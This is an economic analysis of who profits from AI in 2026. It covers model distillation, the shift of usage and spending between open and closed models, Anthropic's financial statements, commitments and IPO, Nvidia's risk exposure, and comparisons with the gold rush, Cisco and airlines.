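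Distillation helps followers more than leaders. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has also complained of distillation and says one actor prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to transfer the abilities of DeepSeek's R1 to another model, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

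Some abilities are easier to copy than others. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs. One with 14 billion parameters scored 93.9% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage several-fold without removing it. By the formula above, that would leave followers roughly 5 months behind, which is close to the measured lags. The evidence is thin, and the growth rates are only approximate.

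Distillation may become less useful as developers sell agents. A rival can learn a lot from a complete answer, but agents learn mainly by trial and error in simulated working environments, which are easier to hide (Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*). A developer can also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers. That protects its lead but reduces what it earns from the model while it is ahead.

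### What share of the money goes to the best models

Businesses on Ramp moved some of their work to cheaper models in the summer of 2026. Roytburg reports that frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Companies had begun to set cheaper models as the default for their staff. Many chose mid-priced ones such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet, so the same two developers kept the business but earned less per token.

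Frontier models can account for less than half of tokens and still most of the spending, because they cost more. If a frontier token costs three times as much as any other, a fall from 53% to 45% of tokens reduces the frontier share of spending only from 77% to 71%. The summer's shift may not have lasted, since Kharazian later found companies moving money back towards frontier models.

The difference is even larger on OpenRouter. Open-weight models handled 78% of its tokens by late November, but closed models accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending, so the average closed token cost at least eight times as much as the average open one. Total spending on OpenRouter had grown 8.4-fold since early January, so spending on closed models probably grew about sixfold or more, even as open models came to handle most of the tokens.

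Only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp use open-weight or Chinese models. This is consistent with OpenRouter's figures, because Ramp counts businesses and OpenRouter counts tokens. If 4 out of 100 companies used open-weight models for huge automated jobs, those models could process most of the 100 companies' tokens.

The two samples are also biased in opposite directions. OpenRouter attracts customers who like to compare models, so its data probably overstates businesses' overall use of open-weight models. Ramp's data probably understates this use, because when a company runs an open-weight model on rented servers, Ramp may see only a bill from a cloud company.

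### Why buyers paid six times as much

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that OpenRouter users still strongly preferred closed models between May and September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue, although they cost roughly six times as much as open models. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed models on GPQA.

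Nagle and Yue also tested whether price and quality could explain the preference. They fitted the equation

log(tokens) = *a* × log(price) + *b* × benchmark scores + *c* × openness

to the models on sale in July 2025, and estimated *c* at between −1.0 and −2.1. This means that an open model received 63% to 88% fewer tokens than a closed one with the same price and scores. For example, the open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in science and coding at less than a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 had far more use. Nagle and Yue calculate that if every buyer had switched whenever an open model was both better and cheaper, average prices would have fallen by about 70%.

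They list many possible reasons buyers didn't switch but can't tell which mattered most. A company may have adjusted its instructions to suit one model, or want a large supplier that it can hold responsible if something goes wrong. Some buyers hadn't noticed the newer models. Others wrongly believed that a Chinese model would send their data to China even when it ran on American servers.

The tests may also have missed real differences in quality. A model with 90% of another's score can be much worse at long tasks, and open models look their best on the kind of public benchmarks that Nagle and Yue used. Nagle and Yue also found that many buyers of closed models could have switched to a better and cheaper closed model, so some of the preference for closed models was probably inertia. Buyers who stay with an old model out of habit still bring its developer revenue, but they are not paying for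 the best model.

Much of the preference for closed models disappeared within about a year. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 20% to more than 70%, and their share of spending rose from 4% to slightly over a quarter. OpenRouter attributes the change to open models becoming good enough to run agents. Misunderstandings and habit would probably have faded more slowly if they had been the main obstacles. Buyers seem to switch quickly once a cheap model can do the job, and to keep using closed models for work it can't do yet. In Interconnects, Lambert similarly writes that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models keep having to catch up.

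### Paying for the frontier without loyalty to a developer

Customers can be willing to pay a lot for a frontier model without caring who makes it. Kharazian told Phillips that business spending on AI is "not particularly sticky" and that billions of dollars can move from one provider to another when a new model appears.

A closed developer's closest competitor is usually another closed developer, which limits the profit it can make from having the best model. Suppose a job costs $1 with the best open-weight model, and doing it with the leading closed model is worth $20 more to the customer. If the leader had no other rivals, it could charge up to $21. Now suppose a second closed developer has a model that is worth $3 less to the customer than the leader's and costs $5 per job to serve. The second developer can cut its price to $5, and the leader then can't charge more than $8, even though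 the customer would still pay $21 if necessary.

Several developers were this close in autumn 2026. On 23 October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind at 166 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Google's best model was then 8 points behind the leader, the same as the average gap Epoch AI had measured between open and closed models earlier in the year.

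List prices show that one model can command a premium only briefly. In Woolf's timeline, the top price held for about three months: Fable 5 in June had the same input and output prices as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in September. But within four weeks of the September launches, both developers had undercut their own top models by more than half. Only customers who wanted the newest model and could not wait a month had to keep paying the full price.

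Anthropic is the best evidence that a single developer can still charge more than its rivals. In early September, businesses on Ramp paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens for Anthropic's models and 48 cents for OpenAI's. Anthropic's price had been nearly double OpenAI's all year. In November, Anthropic's share of business spending rose while OpenAI's fell, according to Kharazian. Part of that shift may reflect OpenAI's deeper price cuts, which reduce its revenue unless customers buy many more tokens. Anthropic's customers may also use its models for harder work. But if buyers cared only about price, Anthropic should have been losing customers to OpenAI all year.

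Lambert expects the frontier developers to become an oligopoly like today's cloud companies, selling technology that is very hard to copy (Interconnects). But a business that leaves its cloud provider has to move its data and rebuild its systems, which helps the provider keep customers even when a rival is just as good. Model developers have much less of this protection, so their premium depends more on staying ahead of other closed developers.

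## Who has earned the profit so far

Nvidia has earned far more from AI than either OpenAI or Anthropic. In the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres brought in about 93% of that revenue. The table compares Nvidia with a cloud business and two closed developers, in billions of dollars.

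| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Profit or loss | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August to October 2026 | 115.8 | +65.3 (net) | +$56 |
| AWS, Amazon's cloud division | July to September 2025 | 33.0 | +11.4 (operating) | +$35 |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 (operating) | −$3 |
| OpenAI | January to March 2026 | 5.7 | −9.3 (operating) | −$163 |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Nvidia's profit is after tax and includes any gains or losses on its investments. The AWS figures come from Amazon's accounts, are a year older than Anthropic's, and cover all of Amazon's cloud services, not only AI. OpenAI's figures come from press reports and cover an earlier quarter than Anthropic's, the first quarter. Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion in that quarter, which was still a much better result than OpenAI's.

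Accounting rules also make developers look less profitable than cloud companies. A developer counts the cost of training a model as an expense immediately, although the model earns money later. A cloud company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it. If each spends $5 billion in January and the cloud company expects its servers to last five years, the developer's profit for the year falls by $5 billion and the cloud company's falls by $1 billion. If better chips make those servers obsolete after three years, the cloud company will have overstated its early profits.

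Nvidia gets paid when it delivers a chip, so much of its profit comes from money that cloud companies and AI developers have invested in the hope of future sales. Revenue from AI users has not yet covered the cost of most of those chips.

### Anthropic's second and third quarters

Anthropic published its accounts in the prospectus for its share sale, so they are more detailed than anything available for OpenAI. The quarterly figures below, in billions of dollars, are unaudited. They come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

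| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other operating costs | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating result | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.1 | $1.7 |

Anthropic calls revenue per dollar of compute its "compute efficiency". This ratio was below $0.70 in the last quarter of 2025 and about $1.40 in the first quarter of 2026, so it was still higher in the third quarter than in all but one of the earlier quarters. The compute includes what Anthropic uses to develop new models, so the ratio is not a gross margin.

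The ratio fell mainly because Anthropic ran short of capacity. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic doesn't say how much more, but a premium of about 50% would be enough to explain the fall from $2.1 to $1.7. Such a premium is plausible, since CoreWeave's contracts of a few months bring in about twice as much per megawatt as IREN's three-year ones. Lower token prices and contractual discounts mattered less. Together they reduced Anthropic's revenue by $600 million, and without them the ratio would have been about $1.8.

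Anthropic made an operating loss because it recorded a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches its employees' donations to charity. The charge required no cash in the quarter. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter. Compute took a larger share of revenue, but most other costs grew more slowly than sales.

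Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure that also leaves out the shares it gives to employees. Nolan reports that its operating margin on this basis was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third, which works out to a profit of about $2.2 billion and $2.5 billion. Leaving out the donation charge is reasonable when comparing two quarters, but pay in shares is a regular cost. Anthropic would have to pay employees more in cash if it stopped giving them shares, and each new share reduces existing shareholders' portion of the company. The adjusted margin therefore overstates what Anthropic keeps.

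Anthropic has also spent little of the money it has raised. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before the share sale and still had $131 billion. OpenAI's operating loss in a single quarter was nearly as large as that $10 billion difference. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets.

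These figures describe a company that was less than a tenth of its size a year earlier, with revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year before, according to Rijo. No company can grow that fast for long, so Anthropic's margins during this period may be a poor guide to its margins once growth slows. Slower growth could raise them if Anthropic no longer has to rent capacity at short notice, or lower them if it has already paid for more capacity than it needs. Five customers also supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and losing even one could change the figures noticeably.

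### Where $100 from a customer goes

For every $100 that Anthropic took in revenue in the third quarter, its costs came to about $103.

| Use of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $58 |
| Donation-matching charge, not paid in cash | $12 |
| Staff, sales and everything else | $33 |
| Left for Anthropic | −$3 |

In the second quarter, compute took $48, all other costs took $44 and Anthropic kept $8.

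We have to make assumptions to trace the $58 further, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't publish what they earn from renting compute to Anthropic. If a cloud company kept 35% of the $58 as operating profit, as AWS did across all its services in 2025, it would earn $20 and spend $38. If servers made up 60% of its costs, as in Epoch AI's estimate for a typical data centre, it would spend about $23 on them. If all of that went to Nvidia, and Nvidia kept 56% of it, Nvidia would earn about $13. If the cloud company kept only 10% of the $58, it would earn $6 and Nvidia about $18.

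Nvidia's share varies much less than the cloud company's, and in both cases it is larger than the $8 Anthropic kept in its better quarter. But Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's and Amazon's own chips, so some of that share goes to those two companies and their suppliers instead. None of these companies publishes its profit on the chips Anthropic uses.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a marketplace charges a fee, the cloud company that owns it earns money both from selling Claude and from the compute that runs Claude.

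### Why Anthropic reported an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was $693 million. Most of the difference was a $72.4 billion accounting charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

A company can report a huge loss because investors think it is doing well. For example, Amazon lent Anthropic $6.2 billion through notes it can exchange for about 1.84 billion shares, or roughly $3.37 a share. Anthropic has to record the notes as a debt at their current value, which rises with its share price. Each extra dollar on the share price adds about $1.84 billion to the debt and the same amount to Anthropic's net loss.

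The charge used no cash and is unrelated to the cost of serving customers, so the operating result is a better guide to Anthropic's business. The charge still reflects a real cost to Anthropic's other shareholders, because Amazon will receive shares for a small fraction of what they are worth. At the $83 investors paid per share in November's sale, Amazon's 1.84 billion shares were worth $152.8 billion (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*).

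Amazon doesn't count this gain in its profit either, because it records changes in the notes' value under other comprehensive income, a separate part of its accounts. The same rise in Anthropic's share price therefore produces a loss at Anthropic and no profit at Amazon. The sum of the two companies' reported profits leaves out one of the largest gains anyone has made from AI.

Such swings will continue after the share sale. A 12% cap on Amazon's ownership meant it could convert only some of the notes, and notes convertible into about 1.55 billion shares remain. When Anthropic's share price rose from $83 to $88.91, the value of the remaining notes rose by about $9 billion, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A fall in the share price would add to Anthropic's net profit.

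### $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. This includes about $125 billion in rent to Broadcom over five years, about $121 billion to Google's cloud and at least $47 billion to Microsoft. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, according to 吕.

Anthropic could avoid some of these payments, because about $214 billion of the total comes with a right to cancel or depends on conditions, such as a partner raising money or a regulator giving approval. But Tully calculates that about 70% of the $630 billion in Anthropic's seven largest infrastructure agreements is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers haven't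 made similar commitments to Anthropic.

In the twelve months after September 2026, Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion for compute it has already ordered (Zinner, 2026, in *Anthropic After the IPO*). If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, it would take in only $68 billion a year, so it has to grow just to cover these payments.

These contracts also limit how Anthropic can benefit from efficiency gains. A developer that rents compute by the hour can rent half as much if its software becomes twice as efficient, but Anthropic will owe the same rent either way. It benefits only if it can sell the extra tokens, use the spare chips for research or rent them to someone else. Rivals with similar gains can cut their prices, and Anthropic may have to follow.

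Suppose that over the next year Anthropic pays $71 billion for compute and $23 billion for everything else, regardless of its sales. The table shows how its cash would change, in billions of dollars, if customers changed how many tokens they use and the average token price fell. The first row shows the figures for the third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four, excluding the donation charge.

| Use | Average price | Revenue | Costs | Result |
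|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 68 | 62 | +6 |
| Doubles | Falls by 25% | 102 | 94 | +8 |
| Doubles | Falls by 50% | 68 | 94 | −26 |
| Grows by 50% | Falls by 50% | 51 | 94 | −43 |

Anthropic needs 38% more revenue to break even. If use doubles, its average price can fall by about 31% before it loses money. Ramp measured a larger fall of 48% between February and October 2026, though part of that came from customers choosing cheaper models and from OpenAI's larger price cuts. The example counts every payment as a cost in the year it is due. Anthropic would spread the cost of any equipment it buys over several years in its accounts, so its reported loss could be smaller.

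Anthropic could survive even the scenario in the last row for some time. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it has since raised about $117 billion more. The larger danger comes after 2027, when the yearly payments grow. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recover what it has promised to spend. He thinks revenue might keep growing fast enough to make that easy, but also that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products might be close to its limit.

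Smaller commitments would also have been risky. Anthropic paid high prices for short-term compute in the third quarter because it had not reserved enough beforehand. It expects to replace some of that compute with cheaper long-term capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct. In some cases it will buy the chips and install them in data centres that other companies operate. Anthropic then avoids part of the cloud company's margin but takes on the risk that the chips lose their value early. The contracts could turn out to be a bargain if chip rents keep rising, but rivals that waited will have lower costs if rents fall.

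### Suppliers that own part of their customer

Seven of the companies that provide Anthropic's compute, directly or indirectly, bought $26.0 billion of its shares in November. Anthropic (2026) names them as Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC's investment company. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each.

Investments like these make it harder to tell how much a supplier has earned. Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares from a developer, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips. With a gross margin of 70%, Nvidia reports $10 billion in revenue and $7 billion in gross profit. But the $10 billion was its own cash coming back, so in effect it has swapped chips that cost $3 billion to make for shares in the developer. Nvidia earns more than $7 billion if the developer succeeds, but loses $3 billion if the shares become worthless, even though it reported a profit on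 the chips.

Circular payments, in which Nvidia invests in companies that then buy its chips, can't explain most of its profit. Nvidia had committed to buy $20 billion of shares in other companies when it reported its results, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Even if all of that money came back as chip orders, it would make up less than a fifth of one quarter's revenue.

The share purchases don't explain Anthropic's revenue either, because money from selling shares doesn't count as revenue. Not all of the $26 billion is new support. Google had still been offering Anthropic $20 billion in financing, and its purchase used up half of that. AMD's $2.5 billion counts towards its promise to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic installs AMD chips. The seven companies' money covers about 3% of Anthropic's commitments, so the rest has to come from customers, other investors or lenders.

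Broadcom takes on more of Anthropic's risk than other equipment sellers do. It leases equipment to Anthropic and also offers to lend it the rent, through notes worth up to $42 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 9% interest is added to the loan instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed $1 billion of rent and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $1.54 billion. This gives Anthropic time to increase its revenue, and Broadcom earns a good return if Anthropic can repay the loan. If Anthropic can't, Broadcom loses the rent and the interest, and is left with older chips.

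Amazon and Google have the most to gain as owners. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, including the shares it can still receive for its notes, was worth about $289 billion at $83 a share, and Google's shares were worth about $147 billion. Even if competition between cloud companies lowers what they earn from renting compute, these stakes could still make AI very profitable for both. But the gains are only on paper, and neither company could sell so many shares quickly without pushing the price down.

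### What investors paid for Anthropic

Anthropic's shares sold for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 the company had planned. They began trading on 19 November, and the sale closed the next day. Investors paid $93.5 billion, about $2 billion of which went to existing shareholders. The suppliers' purchases brought the total to $119.5 billion.

At that price, Anthropic was worth $1.10 trillion counting only the shares that existed after the sale, or $1.51 trillion including those it may still have to issue, such as employees' shares and options and shares due to Amazon. The higher figure gives a better idea of what the whole business would have to earn, because all these owners will share in the profit.

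CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. The shares closed that day at just over $97 and the next day at $88.91, which puts the company's value at about $1.6 trillion on the wider share count.

These values depend on profits that Anthropic has not yet made. To earn 5% a year on a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would need a yearly profit of $75 billion, which is more than its current yearly revenue. Investors clearly don't expect efficiency gains to turn frontier models into a commodity soon, but they have been wrong about AI before, when they sold Nvidia shares after DeepSeek released R1. They had also become less optimistic by November. Before the sale of Anthropic shares, Tully had reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0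 trillion.

Investors seem to have become more cautious about OpenAI as well. According to market reports cited by 吕, OpenAI cut the amount it hoped to raise from $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) still listed $1.25 trillion as the latest target on 4 December. That is the valuation OpenAI hopes investors will accept, so it is weaker evidence of the company's value than the price investors paid for Anthropic's shares.

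## Where the gold-rush comparison fits AI and where it fails

According to the gold-rush saying, the best business is selling shovels, but writers disagree about which companies are the shovel sellers in AI. In November 2026, an investor could therefore have used the saying to justify buying shares in either Nvidia or Anthropic.

### Developers as miners or as shovel sellers

In the usual gold-rush comparison, AI developers are the miners and chips are the shovels. Shah's *The picks and shovels of AI buildout* names Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC and ASML as the main sellers. The Computer History Museum's *The Silicon Gold Rush* (2026) uses the same comparison to introduce a discussion between chip designers from Nvidia and Google.

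Other writers treat companies that build applications as the miners, and models as some of their shovels. In *Everyone Is Building AI Apps. The Real Money Is in Infrastructure* (2026), Kassim lists access to Claude and Gemini among the tools his company, Roar Global, keeps spending more on. Mayfield's *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), published by a venture capital firm, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind alongside Nvidia as sellers of infrastructure.

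The choice matters because the saying depends on miners competing fiercely and shovel sellers facing less competition. Suppose each job takes an hour on a chip that rents for $4, and developers charge application firms $5 a job. A better algorithm lets a chip do ten jobs an hour, so each job costs $0.40 to run. The table shows the effect on 100 jobs.

| | Before | Developers compete like miners | Developers face no competition, like the ideal shovel seller |
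|---|---|---|---|
| Price per job | $5 | $0.50 | $5 |
| Chip owners' revenue | $400 | $40 | $40 |
| Developers' gross profit | $100 | $10 | $460 |
| Application firms' spending on models | $500 | $50 | $500 |

The same algorithm either more than quadruples the developers' gross profit or cuts it by 90%, depending only on how much competition we assume they face. The gold-rush comparison was supposed to help us work out how much competition to assume.

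Chip owners lose 90% of their revenue in both cases if the number of jobs stays the same. At $0.50 a job, though, application firms may order many more, and ten times as many would restore the chip owners' revenue. At $5 they have no new reason to order more. Chip owners therefore do better when developers compete on price, so no single outcome is best for every company on Mayfield's list.

If chip rents fell to $0.40 an hour instead, developers would save as much. But chip owners would have to supply 100 hours of computing for $40, compared with 10 hours with the better algorithm.

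The price cuts of 2026 suggest that developers of small and mid-sized models compete much like miners. A developer with the best model can act more like a shovel seller without rivals, but usually only for a few months.

### Where chips and tokens differ from shovels and gold

California's storekeepers soon had many competitors, while only a few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia and its suppliers are therefore in a stronger position than the storekeepers were.

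California's water companies are a closer match. Miners needed flowing water to wash gravel, but less than 3% of the Sierra Nevada's yearly rain and snow falls in summer, according to *The Alchemy of Hydraulic Mining* (Isenberg, 2005). A company with dams and ditches above a mining camp could be the camp's only reliable supplier. A typical contract gave it 10% of the net proceeds from using its water. The Natoma Water Company's first dam washed out after a year, but its rebuilt system was so profitable that the owners reorganised the company in 1853 with $600,000 of capital.

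Water companies also sold water to miners on credit. Small mines typically went into debt for it, and most eventually forfeited their claims to the water companies, according to the local history *Omega Diggings / South Yuba* (2018). The companies then owned both the mines and the water needed to work them.

Nvidia's financial stake in its customers goes beyond the shares it buys in them. *Is Nvidia the Next Cisco?* (South, 2026) reports that Nvidia has made $32 billion in commitments to smaller cloud companies in deals that include a share of revenue. It has also given guarantees worth up to $118 billion, under which it may have to pay if other companies can't. Of this, $105 billion supports a data-centre campus in Ohio that will house Nvidia's equipment for OpenAI. Nvidia could cover all its guarantees with less than six months' profit at its latest rate. But it would be most likely to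 have to pay when demand for chips was weak, as with its promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity.

AI output also differs from gold in how its price is set. The United States Mint turned gold into coins at a fixed rate of about $20.67 an ounce, so a miner who found twice as much gold earned twice as much, without lowering the price other miners received. A developer that gets twice as many tokens from its chips may have to sell them at half the price, because its rivals have probably become more efficient too.

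But the miners were using up a limited stock of gold. By Isenberg's figures, California's gold output averaged about $55 million a year between 1849 and 1858 but $25 million a year over the next 16 years, despite better equipment. AI developers have no comparable stock to use up, and cheaper tokens can make new uses worthwhile.

AI developers also improve their own tools, often in secret. Miners invented methods too, but anyone watching could copy them, as when Edward Matteson used a hose to wash down a gravel bank. OpenAI's rivals couldn't watch GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the software that runs on OpenAI's chips. Unlike a better shovel, a better model can also help its developer find the next improvement.

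### When better tools favoured large miners

Writers who use the comparison usually have in mind cheap tools that let in newcomers and drive down everyone's earnings. Hydraulic mining had the opposite effect, because it replaced the pans, picks and shovels that miners owned with large systems that investors owned.

Isenberg puts the cost of a ditch at $4,000 to $17,000 a mile. The North Bloomfield Company's main ditch was 55 miles long, so it would have cost between $220,000 and $935,000 at those rates. The Eureka Lake and Yuba Canal Company had spent more than $1 million on its reservoirs and ditches by 1876. In 1871 an observer, John Kincade, wrote that mining was now "conducted by the few having capital to invest".

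A simple example shows why small miners couldn't compete. Suppose a hillside contains 20 cents' worth of gold in each ton of gravel. A crew with shovels and a sluice spends $1 to wash a ton, so the hillside is worthless to them. A company spends $500,000 on dams, ditches and water cannons, after which each ton costs 5 cents to wash. It earns 15 cents a ton and recovers its investment after about 3.3 million tons, which takes 11 months at 10,000 tons a day.

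AI has both kinds of efficiency gain. A published method that makes small training runs cheaper is like a better pan, because almost any developer can use it. A method that works well only with enormous amounts of compute is more like a water cannon. The experiments on algorithmic progress described earlier suggest that some important gains depend on scale. Cheaper AI can therefore let more companies build ordinary models while making it harder for them to reach the frontier.

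The large mining companies' hydraulic mines washed huge amounts of debris into the rivers, burying farmland downstream. The companies didn't pay for most of this damage, and their business suffered badly when a federal court stopped the dumping in 1884.

### Cisco and the telecom boom

In *Picks & Shovels*, Vespremi expects the companies selling picks and shovels to be "the last ones standing" when the AI boom ends. The telecom boom of the late 1990s is a good test of this idea. Telephone and network companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and Cisco sold many of the routers and switches that direct internet traffic. In March 2000, Cisco was briefly the world's most valuable company, worth more than $500 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

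The table shows what happened to Cisco's business. Its financial years end in July, and the profits exclude special charges such as write-offs of unsold stock.

| Financial year | Sales | Profit before special charges |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $18.9 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2001 | $22.3 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2002 | $18.9 billion | $2.9 billion |

The yearly totals don't show how suddenly demand collapsed. Cisco's orders went from 70% growth in September 2000 to a 30% fall by January 2001, according to an analysis by the research firm MacroStrategy reproduced in Kotok's *Two Huangs don't make a right* (2026). Sales were $6.7 billion in the quarter that ended that January, according to Cisco (2002), then fell to $4.7 billion and $4.3 billion in the next two quarters. CNNMoney's *Cisco's profit slides* (2001) reports a $2.2 billion charge for excess stock, which contributed to the $1.01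 billion net loss that Cisco (2001) announced for the year.

By October 2002 investors valued Cisco at around $60 billion, 88% less than at its peak, although its yearly sales were the same as in 2000. Its market value had fallen from about $26 to about $3 for each dollar of yearly sales. The shares didn't close above their March 2000 high of $80.06 until 10 December 2025, according to CNBC's *Cisco's stock closes at record for first time since dot-com peak* (2025). Cisco survived, as Vespremi's rule predicts, but anyone who bought at the top had to wait more than 25 years to get their money back, not counting dividends. Nortel, another large equipment maker, went bankrupt in 2009.

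MacroStrategy thinks Nvidia could follow Cisco, partly because customers have ordered more chips than they need. In a shortage, a cloud company that needs 100 chips may order 200 because it expects to receive only half. When supply improves, it cancels the extra 100, so its orders halve though its needs haven't changed. Rising chip rents during most of 2026 are evidence against a large stockpile of idle chips, but they don't show how many future orders customers would cancel.

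Nvidia would be badly exposed if they did. South reports that the company has $390 billion in supply commitments, equal to about ten months of revenue at its latest rate, and that three direct customers account for 36% of its sales. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, so its sales hadn't started to fall. But Cisco's orders collapsed within four months, so that could change quickly.

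Nvidia's shares were much cheaper relative to profit than Cisco's had been at their peak. On 20 November 2026 Nvidia was worth $3.03 trillion, and its share price was more than 47% below its October peak, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026). That value was about 12 times its annualized profit for the latest quarter. Cisco's peak value was more than 125 times its profit for 2000, even before special charges. Nvidia's investors were paying much less for future growth, and their main risk was that current profits wouldn't last. Huang's resignation and investigations into the company had helped push the shares down.

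Many of the companies that built the networks did worse than Cisco. Global Crossing and WorldCom both filed for bankruptcy in 2002, but their cables stayed in place. Cheap capacity later helped companies that sent large amounts of data, such as Netflix, which began streaming films in 2007, and YouTube.

Kassim writes that the companies powering the internet captured the most value in the dot-com era. Google is a major exception. It began as a website, and by 20 November 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, was worth $3.24 trillion, more than Nvidia. Cheap networks alone can't explain this success, because competitors could use them too. Google also had a search engine that rivals struggled to match and a large advertising business built on it. Application firms need a similar advantage to profit from cheap AI.

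### Airlines and their passengers

Airlines show how little a company may gain from decades of better technology. Modern jets use much less fuel per passenger than those of the 1960s, but competing airlines have passed most of the savings on as lower fares. Airlines can buy the same aircraft as their rivals, and a flight costs almost as much to operate half empty as full, so an airline with unsold seats has good reason to cut fares. United, Delta and American all filed for bankruptcy between 2002 and 2011.

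This comparison fits companies that host the same open-weight models well. It fits closed developers less well because they build their own models and keep the weights private, like an airline that designs its own aircraft and refuses to sell them to anyone else.

Aircraft makers are the airline industry's shovel sellers. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, yet Boeing lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, after two fatal crashes and then the pandemic. A supplier with only one major rival can still lose money if its product fails or its customers stop buying.

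### Finding what is scarce

Owczarek thinks the saying about shovels has become a cliché, and that it is more useful to ask who controls the scarce inputs that AI depends on. The gold rush is a good reason to ask this, because the scarce input changed several times within a few years. First it was rich gravel with few miners on it, then goods from the East, and later water. Whoever had each one did well while it was scarce, whether or not they sold tools.

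In AI, the scarce input could be advanced chips, a model that rivals can't yet match, or a company's access to its customers' records. Which of these will stay scarce depends on how quickly TSMC can add capacity, how soon other developers can match a new model, and how easily customers can leave. We can't predict that from who got rich in California.
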